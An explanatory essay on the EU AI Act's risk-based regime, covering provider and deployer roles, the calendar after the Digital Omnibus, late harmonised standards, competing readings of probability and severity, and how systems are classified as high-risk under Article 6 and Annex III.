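# Risk-based assessment of AI systems under the EU AI Act and the "what if" method of anticipating harms

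## The EU AI Act, the organisations it binds and the dates that apply

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds organisations in every member state directly, without national legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start on later dates. Those duties increase with risk. Organisations that build systems capable of serious harm, and some that use them, must work out beforehand what that harm could be. The Act does not specify a method for doing this. Industrial safety engineers do it by asking "what if...?" in a structured way, and AI researchers recommended this method for companies' internal audits in 2020.

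Under Article 1, the Act aims to create a single market for AI with one set of rules and to encourage wide uptake of AI that people can trust. It also aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, among which the article includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. EU product law has long covered health and safety, and a lift manufacturer can test a cable by loading it until it snaps. There is no comparable test for unfair treatment, which is much of the reason AI is difficult to assess. The European Commission explains on its overview page *AI Act* that people often cannot find out why a system reached its decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or in an application for public benefits.

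### Providers and deployers

Suppose a software company develops a program that scores exam papers and sells it under its own name. The company is the provider, and a secondary school that buys the program and uses it to score its pupils' papers is the deployer.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of the definitions of provider and deployer. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A school that hires a contractor to write the program and then runs it under the school's name is both a provider and a deployer. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a parent who runs practice essays through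 the same program at home has no deployer's duties.

The Act applies to providers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is intended for use in the EU. Importers and distributors have duties too. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems that exist solely for scientific research. Development work before a system goes on sale is also exempt, unless the developer tests the system in real-world conditions.

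Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) summarises in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The school might put its own name on the scoring program and pass it on to neighbouring schools. It might retrain the program on its own old papers, which is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for the change in its conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Or it might use a general chatbot, sold for drafting and summarising, to grade the final exams. This needs no programming, and a school could do it without noticing that its legal position had changed.

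### The classes of system

The Commission describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as the exam-scoring program and software that sorts CVs, may be sold but carry the heaviest duties. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content carry transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. The Act leaves other systems almost unregulated, and the Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, on which other companies build their products. This chapter came out of negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. *AI Act*, a briefing from the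 Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, when most high-risk duties were due to start. The technical standards that providers needed and the national authorities that would supervise providers were both behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. This led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

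Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). The text is dated 8 July. According to the law firm Cooley, it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the regulation's preamble contradicts this.

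The calendar below combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the amended Articles 111 and 113. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
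| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material); machine-readable marking for generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in each member state |
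| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of high-risk systems for public authorities, including older ones |

By early December 2026, the provisions in the first four rows of the table had taken effect. The postponed provisions include Article 9, which requires providers to manage risk, and Article 27, which requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty to assess harm therefore begins on 2 December 2027 at the earliest for the exam-scoring company and the school.

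Besides moving dates, the Omnibus softened the AI literacy duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the 2024 text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime and left the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law. It made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It added a fine for breaches of Article 25(2), which normally requires the original provider to cooperate with a deployer that has taken over its role. It kept the four risk classes and the core duties for high-risk systems.

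Parliament and Council state in the recitals that the aim was to ease compliance without lowering the level of protection. That fairly describes the content of the core high-risk duties, but it is harder to defend when it comes to which systems those duties will reach. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date stays outside the Act's high-risk regime until its design changes significantly. The recitals apply this to the type and model, so one lawfully sold unit covers later units of the same design. If the exam-scoring company makes its first sale in November 2027 and never significantly alters the design, it can keep selling the program to private schools without ever carrying out the assessment. Moving the deadline back sixteen months gives providers that much longer to bring systems in under the exemption.

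For high-risk systems already on the market and meant for public authorities, the exemption appears to end on 2 August 2030, a date also in the 2024 text. The sentence setting that date is in the paragraph on systems already on the market and begins "In any case", which suggests that it gives no extra time to new systems. Cooley reads it more broadly, as an extended deadline for any high-risk system meant for public authorities. On the narrower reading, a state school that buys a newly launched scoring program in 2028 would not have until 2030 to comply, and neither would the program's provider.

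### Harmonised standards and their late arrival

The Act's requirements are general. For example, Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process but leaves much of the technique open. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. The Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. It sends a request to recognised standards organisations, which for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC, and their committees draft the standard. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A provider who then follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A provider may take another approach, but must then show with its own evidence that the approach meets the law.

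The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October they agreed on a faster procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents as exceptional and temporary. National members and stakeholders comment on a draft during its enquiry. If the draft passes, it can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A first edition can therefore be published with faults that commenters have already pointed out.

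The first standard was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC announced it in July 2026, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Publication alone does not create the presumption of conformity, which began when the Commission's decision took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this to 14 October 2026. Counts of the standards differ because some include those that are published but not harmonised. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists a published 2026 standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while European Parliament Research, in its October 2026 update, counts EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard so far.

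The missing standard most relevant to anticipating harm is prEN 18228, on risk management. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, it will cover how providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. It applies to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it requires providers to set objective criteria for the risk they will accept. DIN, the German standards body, was still collecting comments on the draft until 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). The iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, though that may slip, given the record so far. If the date holds, providers will have about eight months with the finished text before the Annex III duties begin. They will have less time with a legal presumption of conformity,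 because the Commission must first review the standard and publish its reference. The Luxembourg list also includes a checklist for AI risk management, which is being prepared as a technical report rather than a standard.

So a provider that starts preparing now has an official template for organising its compliance, but only a draft for identifying how its system might affect people. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the code of practice it recommends to their providers carries no presumption of conformity.

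On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request has some merit, because the committees drafting the standards will in practice decide much of what counts as adequate care for fundamental rights.

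### Classifying, assessing and auditing

Classifying a system, assessing its risks and auditing that work are separate tasks that are easily confused. Classification settles which duties apply. The exam-scoring company compares its program's intended purpose with the Act's rules and classifies it as high-risk, whether or not the program marks down pupils who write in their second language. Finding that out requires a risk assessment, in which the company, and in some cases the school, works out what harm the program could do and to whom, how probable and severe that harm is, and what would reduce it. The result is a list of risks with measures against them. In an audit, people independent of the work examine that list and how it was produced. They check whether the company did what it recorded, whether the evidence supports the ratings, and whether anything was left out, such as the pupils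 writing in their second language. The Act's term "conformity assessment" can mislead, because it means the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. It checks work already done, so it is closer to an audit than to a risk assessment.

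## What the Act means by risk

The exam-scoring company must know what counts as a risk before it can rate the risks of its program, and so must any auditor who checks the ratings. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the Digital Omnibus did not change this definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives 68 definitions, but none for harm, probability, severity or combination. During the negotiations, Parliament also wanted to define "significant risk". Its text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, listed severity, intensity, probability and duration, along with the risk's ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group. The final Act still uses the idea of significant risk to classify systems but does not define it.

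In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) trace the wording of the Act's definition of risk, in Article 3(2), to technical risk analysis, which assumes that risk can be calculated. The Act applies this definition to health and safety, where calculation is often feasible, and also to fundamental rights such as dignity, free expression and a fair trial. According to the paper, neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its later guidelines offer a method of calculation. Gasiola and colleagues find several defensible readings of each term in the definition, which can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

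### Probability of what?

Gasiola and colleagues show that the Act is ambiguous throughout about which event a probability refers to. A weather forecast can be ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that there is a 40% chance of rain at any given moment, in which case some rain during the day is close to certain.

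Suppose the exam-scoring program wrongly fails a pupil once in every 10,000 papers, and schools run 50,000 papers through it each year. If the event is a wrong fail on one particular paper, its probability is 0.0001, which sounds negligible. If the event is at least one wrong fail during the year, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. The expected number of wrong fails is 50,000 × 0.0001, which is 5 a year. The company could truthfully put any of these figures in its sales brochure, and it is easy to guess which one it would choose.

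The 99.3% assumes that errors are independent, but software errors often aren't, because a program that misreads one pupil's phrasing will misread everyone who writes that way. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one wrong fail in a given year but leaves the average at five, so more years have none and some have far more than five. It can also concentrate the harm in one group. If all five wrong fails are among the 500 papers written by pupils working in their second language, the rate for those pupils is 1 in 100, a hundred times the overall rate. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that risk analysis tends to work with society-wide totals and the average citizen, and so can overlook even immense harm to individuals.

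Small harms raise the opposite problem. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly. An assessor who treats each post as a separate event will find almost no harm, even if a year of posts does a lot of damage.

A harm may also be possible even though nobody has seen it yet. Say the company tests its program on 1,000 old papers and finds no wrong fails. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who identifies probability with frequency in the data, may report a probability of zero. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of this size would still find no wrong fails about 90% of the time, so the result is poor evidence that the program is safe.

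A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a spread of belief about the rate before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every possible rate as equally likely, the estimate after 1,000 clean papers is 1/1,002, or about 1 in 1,000. That prior is crude, and a better-informed one would give a different number, but no sensible prior gives zero. Careful frequentists would add a confidence bound to their estimate of zero, and the upper 95% bound here is about 3 in 1,000. Over 50,000 papers, the forecast is therefore no wrong fails using the frequentist estimate, about 50 using the Bayesian estimate, or as many as 150 using the upper bound.

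The choice between these estimates changes a company's incentives. If no observed harm counts as no risk, the easiest way to get a good rating is to collect little data, as Gasiola and colleagues warn. If the company has to report the upper bound, it benefits from testing more, and it would need around 30,000 papers with no observed harm to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. I think this is a strong reason for regulators to ask for the upper bound, at least where the harm is serious.

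Some harms can't be tested this way, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon. Ebers distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can quantify the effects. The Act's definition of risk doesn't treat uncertainty separately. For such a harm, an assessor can honestly enter a wide range or "unknown", but not zero.

### Severity without a unit

Money is the usual unit for comparing different kinds of harm, and it works tolerably for lost property or lost business. Courts also use it for some injuries to rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, the EU's judges awarded €400 in damages to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But the award doesn't show how to compare a data transfer with, for instance, a wrongly failed exam, and nobody has a plausible price for free expression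 or the rule of law. The Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not express the impact on fundamental rights in money.

Many injuries to rights cause no measurable loss. A person whose data leaks may lose no money but still worry for years about what strangers know. Severity also depends on who judges it. A house may be worth more to its owner than to the market, and the European Court of Human Rights takes the applicant's own perception into account. Measuring harm in money can also distort comparisons. If the exam-scoring company measured the harm of a wrong fail by lost earnings, the harm would look smaller for a pupil heading into low-paid work.

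An ordinal scale ranks harms, for example as low, medium and high, without needing a unit or specifying how far apart they are. Most people would agree, without assigning a number to either harm, that a mistaken failing grade is worse if it is discovered after the university places have gone than if a teacher corrects it the next morning. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that court decisions can supply such rankings, because a court ranks two interests when it puts data protection above a firm's freedom to do business in a particular case. They treat the Annex III list of sensitive uses as a ranking by the legislature.

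Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, criticise existing methods for explaining severity with synonyms such as "gravity" and "magnitude". They propose more concrete questions about how long the infringement lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it could reach, how serious the person, the group and society at large think it is, and what it changes in people's lives. Each answer is rated low, medium or high, and a human then judges the case as a whole. This leaves plenty of room for disagreement, but two assessors who differ can find out whether they differ about duration or about something else.

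However, ranks don't support arithmetic. If low, medium and high become 1, 2 and 3, and severity is multiplied by probability, a harm with high severity and low probability scores 3, while a harm that is medium on both scores 4 and ranks as worse. If the severity ranks become 1, 10 and 100 instead, the scores are 100 and 20, and the first harm is worse by a factor of five. Both numberings keep the ranks in the same order. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes a matrix, part of a tool named FRIAct, that scores the severity and probability of the impact on each Charter right and calculates a significance score. The paper reasonably calls the result "semi-quantitative". Anyone reading such a score needs to know how far apart the designers set the numbers for each rank.

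### Two ways to combine them

The textbook combination is expected risk. It multiplies the probability of each possible event by the severity of the harm and adds up the products:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

E stands for an event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. The two example systems and their severity points are invented, and each system has one harm. The first sorts emergency calls and could fatally delay an ambulance. The second books slots for parents' evenings and could send a family at the wrong time.

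| System | Probability of the harm in a year | Severity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call sorter | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Parents'-evening scheduler | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |

The scheduler's expected risk is twice the call sorter's. A regulator who set the threshold for high risk at 1.5 would regulate the scheduler but not the call sorter. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk, since an extreme harm can have a low expected risk if its probability is small.

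In what they call a severity-first approach, the assessor sets a severity threshold, say 100 points, and estimates probabilities only for the harms above it. The call sorter now moves to the top of the list and the scheduler drops out. A probability-first approach with a cut-off of 0.01 would discard the call sorter before anyone considered how a delayed ambulance could harm a patient.

Severity-first can work with ranks, a practical advantage that Gasiola and colleagues could have emphasized more. The expected-risk ordering in the table depends on the exact severity figure. If the fatal delay scored 3,000 instead of 1,000, its expected risk would be 3 and the order would flip. To apply a severity-first rule, an assessor only needs to know that a death lies above the line and a missed appointment below it.

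A severity-first rule can also miss harms that are small for each person but affect many people. A harm scored at 5 points stays below the threshold even if a million people suffer it, unless the assessor treats the accumulated damage as one event. The rule would miss the harm in the social media example for this reason. Applying it therefore requires deciding beforehand how to group harms, which the Act does not specify.

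### Does the Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that it does, implicitly. Their main evidence is Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. Point (h) bans police use of real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, and does not mention the likelihood of harm. They reason that if the test were expected risk, a very severe but very improbable impact would count as mild, and the Act could not ban practices regardless of probability. Where Article 5 does mention likelihood, they read it as a second step after severity. They see the same order in Annex III, which lists uses with severe impacts, and Article 6(3), which then exempts some of those systems from the high-risk class.

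The argument from point (h) is weaker than it looks. A camera system that scans every face in a square interferes with the privacy of everyone who crosses the square. The probability of that interference is close to 1, so the legislature may have left probability out because there was no need to estimate it. Such a system would also have a very high expected risk.

Point (b) of Article 5, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, applies where a system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. This counts against reading risk as expected risk, because the ban excludes trivial harms, even near-certain ones. But the harm must be both significant and at least reasonably likely, so the order in which an assessor checks these conditions does not affect the result. The ban does not cover a grave harm that is merely conceivable.

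Better support comes from a provision that Gasiola and colleagues do not discuss. When the European Parliament and Council of the European Union added the ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material in the Omnibus, they took the severity of such material as given. If a provider does not intend its system to produce the material, the ban on selling the system depends only on likelihood, judged by whether the design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and on whether adequate safeguards are missing.

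Article 6(3) fits a severity-first reading of the Act less well. The European Commission's *Article 6* page shows that a listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the conditions for this concern the system's task and don't mention probability. A system that profiles people stays in the class however improbable the harm. On balance, the Act clearly does not let probability and severity trade off freely, as expected risk would. It is reasonable to interpret the Act's structure as putting severity first, but no court has yet confirmed this.

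Malgieri and Santos reach a similar order by different reasoning. They say severity logically precedes likelihood, because an assessor has to know which interference is in question before estimating how likely it is. That is sound advice about which to assess first, but it doesn't show that severity should weigh more in the final rating.

Gasiola and colleagues would add to this the balancing of a system's risk against its purpose and the cost of regulating it. Article 5, for example, bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons. Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, objects that the Act considers only harms and has no risk-benefit analysis. He contrasts it with the EU's medical device law, which lets a manufacturer justify a risk by the benefit to patients. Both descriptions are partly right. The legislature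 weighed benefits when it wrote the lists and exceptions, but Article 3(2) does not include benefit in its definition of risk, and a provider cannot lower its program's risk rating by showing how much marking time it saves teachers.

### Rights as limits

Some legal scholars think that assessing rights in terms of risk rests on a misunderstanding of what a right is. Ebers, drawing on Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, argues that human rights are a non-negotiable minimum and that an activity is either legal or illegal. Violations differ in scale and culpability, but nobody can simply rank them from trivial to serious. On this view, a company that discriminates against five pupils has wronged five people, and it can't defend itself by pointing to the 49,995 correctly marked papers, a defence that risk scores encourage.

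Malgieri and Santos accept that a right is either violated or not, but they argue that an assessor working beforehand mostly examines interference, which comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them in the crowd is worse, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is near the extreme. At some point on this scale a court will find a violation. The EU's Court of Justice also treats interference as a matter of degree, holding in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that whether a state may limit certain privacy rights depends on measuring how serious the interference is. Gasiola and colleagues add the practical argument that, unless the law regulates every AI system equally, someone has to sort the systems by how much they threaten rights.

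This answers the claim that rights admit no degrees, but not the worry about trade-offs. An assessor who can grade interferences may still not be justified in accepting a violation because it is rare or because others benefit. Gasiola and colleagues come close to the critics' view when they say that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose. But they also allow a very low probability of harm to move such a system from the prohibited class to the high-risk class, and someone who regards rights as boundaries would object to that.

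The Act's wording is inconsistent on whether harm to fundamental rights comes in degrees. Article 6(3) refers to a significant risk of harm to fundamental rights, which implies that it does. But the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) includes any infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, while it includes harm to health or property only if that harm is serious. The safest course for an assessor is to use severity ranks to decide what to investigate first and how thoroughly, but to aim to prevent any probable violation, whatever its score.

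### Risk hacking

With so many readings available, a company can choose the one that suits it. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and fear that it will put systems in too low a class. The exam-scoring company could do it without giving any false figures. It could count harm per paper instead of per year, test on 1,000 papers and report zero, average the result over all pupils, and set severity at the price of having a paper re-marked. Each choice can reasonably be defended, but together they would let the company report no risk from a system that produces five wrong fails a year, perhaps all among second-language pupils.

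Gasiola and colleagues argue from incentives and cite no company that has done this, which is unsurprising because the high-risk duties have not started yet. Companies also have less opportunity to do it than the warning suggests, at least in classification. The exam-scoring program is high-risk because of its purpose, whatever its error rate. Numbers matter more later, when the provider judges whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after its protective measures, is acceptable.

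Regulators have so far concentrated on a different tactic, in which a provider describes or designs a system so that it seems to fall outside the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. Requiring a human to be involved is not enough to avoid it either, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. The law firm Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* adds that, under the draft, the linked actions of connected systems are assessed together, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk function into harmless-looking parts.

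Under these general principles, a provider still has to decide which event to count, what to report after a test that finds no errors, and how to space a severity scale. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would take little work. The exam-scoring company would report separate rates per paper, per year and for second-language pupils, each with an upper bound, alongside a severity rank and the reasons for it. If the program looks safe by only one of these rates, an auditor knows where to start asking questions.

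## How a system comes to be classed as high-risk

Parliament and the Council judged in advance which types of system are high-risk and set them out in lists. A provider classifies its system by comparing it with those lists rather than estimating the probability or severity of harm. The emergency-call sorter in the earlier example is high-risk because point 5(d) of Annex III includes the sorting of emergency calls. The parents'-evening scheduler is not on any list, so it is not high-risk.

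The provider first asks whether the product is an AI system, then whether Article 5 bans what it does, then whether it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and finally whether Annex III lists its use. Much of the detail comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

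### AI systems and banned practices

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference usually decides whether software meets this definition. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore covers an essay scorer that learned from thousands of marked papers but not a program that checks multiple-choice answers against a fixed key, even though a typing error in the key could fail a whole year group.

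If Article 5 bans the practice, classification stops there, and risk management cannot make the system lawful. Most systems that are exempt from a ban through an exception are classed as high-risk. For example, emotion recognition at work is not banned when used for medical or safety reasons, but it is high-risk.

A system's classification also depends on the technical means it uses. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a system that infers emotions from how someone types as biometric, but not one that infers them from what the person writes. A school that inferred pupils' moods from their keystrokes would normally break the law, while one that inferred them from their essays would fall outside the biometric rules, although pupils might see little difference.

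### Products and their safety components

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

The Omnibus narrowed this test. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, user assistance or performance. Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, adds that putting AI into a regulated product does not by itself give the AI a safety function. A third-party assessment also no longer counts if it is required only because of, for example, radio interference that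 endangers nobody.

However, Article 6(1b) still treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a lift manufacturer adds AI that sends cars to busy floors to shorten the wait. The AI is a convenience feature if its failure would only make people wait longer, but it is a safety component if a failure could open the doors between floors, regardless of how it is marketed. To classify the system, the manufacturer must therefore imagine how it could fail, which the Annex III route does not require.

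*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, gives some of the Commission's examples. Collision detection in machinery is a safety component, while music recommendation in a connected toy is not. The Commission drafted these before the Omnibus became law. Collision detection still looks like a safety component under the new definition, but its requirements will now come through the machinery law.

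### Listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It gives an exhaustive list of particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in one of these areas. The four uses listed for education are deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits someone, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. The exam-scoring program evaluates learning outcomes, which is a listed use. A program that draws up the school timetable is also used in education, but its use is not listed.

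The European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so an auditor can check the classification largely by reading them. Having a teacher confirm every grade does not change how a grading program is classified, because the program's purpose stays the same. The provider must classify the system before it goes on sale.

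Small differences in purpose can change whether a system is classed as high-risk. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip only verifies identity, which Annex III leaves out. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the Commission treats it as remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists. The classification can also depend on whose behalf the system is used on. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system is not a law enforcement system. That could change if the police asked the firm to support them in a specific case.

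### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class by showing that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The exemption does not apply to products and safety components under Article 6(1). The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines, some with slight changes.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
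| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, with proper human review | Comparing completed benefit checks to find deviations | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
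| Preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

Under Article 6(3), a system that meets one of the article's conditions may count as posing no "significant risk of harm" even if some risk remains, because such a system typically does not materially influence a decision. Nobody assesses the risk separately, and the European Commission does not accept the argument that a system should be exempt simply because it is very safe. For example, a sorter might be exempt even if it often put applications in the wrong folder, but an exam scorer that wrongly failed one pupil in a million would not be.

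The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, human review of a deviation must be "meaningful and comprehensive", so an official who only clicks through the system's warnings would not meet that condition.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting their behaviour is. Profiling is excluded because the exemption's four conditions describe tasks that leave the judgement to a human, and a profile is itself a judgement about someone.

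Profiling can keep a system high-risk even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistent recruitment decisions by evaluating the personal characteristics of the interviewers. The tool could meet the condition on decision patterns, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the interviewers. This is in some tension with recital 53, which illustrates the same condition with a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. A tool that only reports unusual marks may qualify for the exemption, but one that also labels the teacher a harsh marker is probably profiling the teacher.

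A provider that claims the exemption assesses its own system. Before selling the system, the provider must record its intended purpose, the listed use, which condition the provider relies on and why, and why the system does not count as profiling. The provider must show this record to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules, the authority can order corrections and fine the provider.

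The Omnibus kept the registration duty, which the European Union describes in recital 22 as crucial for public accountability. But it deleted two items from the required entry: the list of member states where the system is available and the short summary of the provider's grounds. A school looking up an admissions tool will therefore see which condition the provider relied on, but not the argument for it. The Act requires the provider to show that argument only to the authorities, so the school should ask the provider for it before buying.

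### A spam filter, a document sorter and a general assistant

A spam filter that learns from examples is an AI system. Article 5 does not ban blocking junk mail, an email filter is not ordinarily a regulated product or a safety component, and Annex III does not list it. The filter is therefore not high-risk. It could foreseeably cause serious harm, for example by sending a university's offer letter to the junk folder so that the applicant misses the deadline, but this does not affect its classification. The filter would be high-risk if the provider sold it to universities to screen out weak applications, because Annex III lists deciding on admission.

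A tool that only sorts incoming documents needs the exemption only if it is put to a listed use. Sorting a company's invoices is not a listed use, so there is nothing to exempt or register. Sorting applications to a school falls within a listed use, so the tool needs the exemption to avoid being classed as high-risk. It qualifies if it files applications by grade or detects duplicates, but not if it scores applications or hides some of them.

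The European Commission assesses connected systems together, so the sorter also loses its exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences admissions. A provider that sells components therefore needs to know what its customers connect them to.

A general assistant sold "for any task" is the hardest of the three to classify. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An assistant that can grade essays would then be high-risk even if its provider never mentioned schools. To avoid this, the provider must clearly and concretely exclude high-risk uses in all its materials.

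This stretches the Act's definition of intended purpose from uses the provider specifies to uses it failed to rule out. It also makes foreseeability part of purpose, whereas the Act's definitions connect it with misuse. The Court of Justice might not accept that. But under a literal reading, providers that marketed their systems most vaguely would have the lightest duties, and the Commission has good reason to prevent this.

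A provider that properly excludes high-risk uses moves the burden to the customer. A school that grades exams with the assistant anyway becomes the provider under Article 25, and the original provider would normally have to give it documentation and technical access. The wording that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in the Omnibus removes this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The school would then have to assess a system it did not build and might have no right to examine.

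### Online compliance checkers

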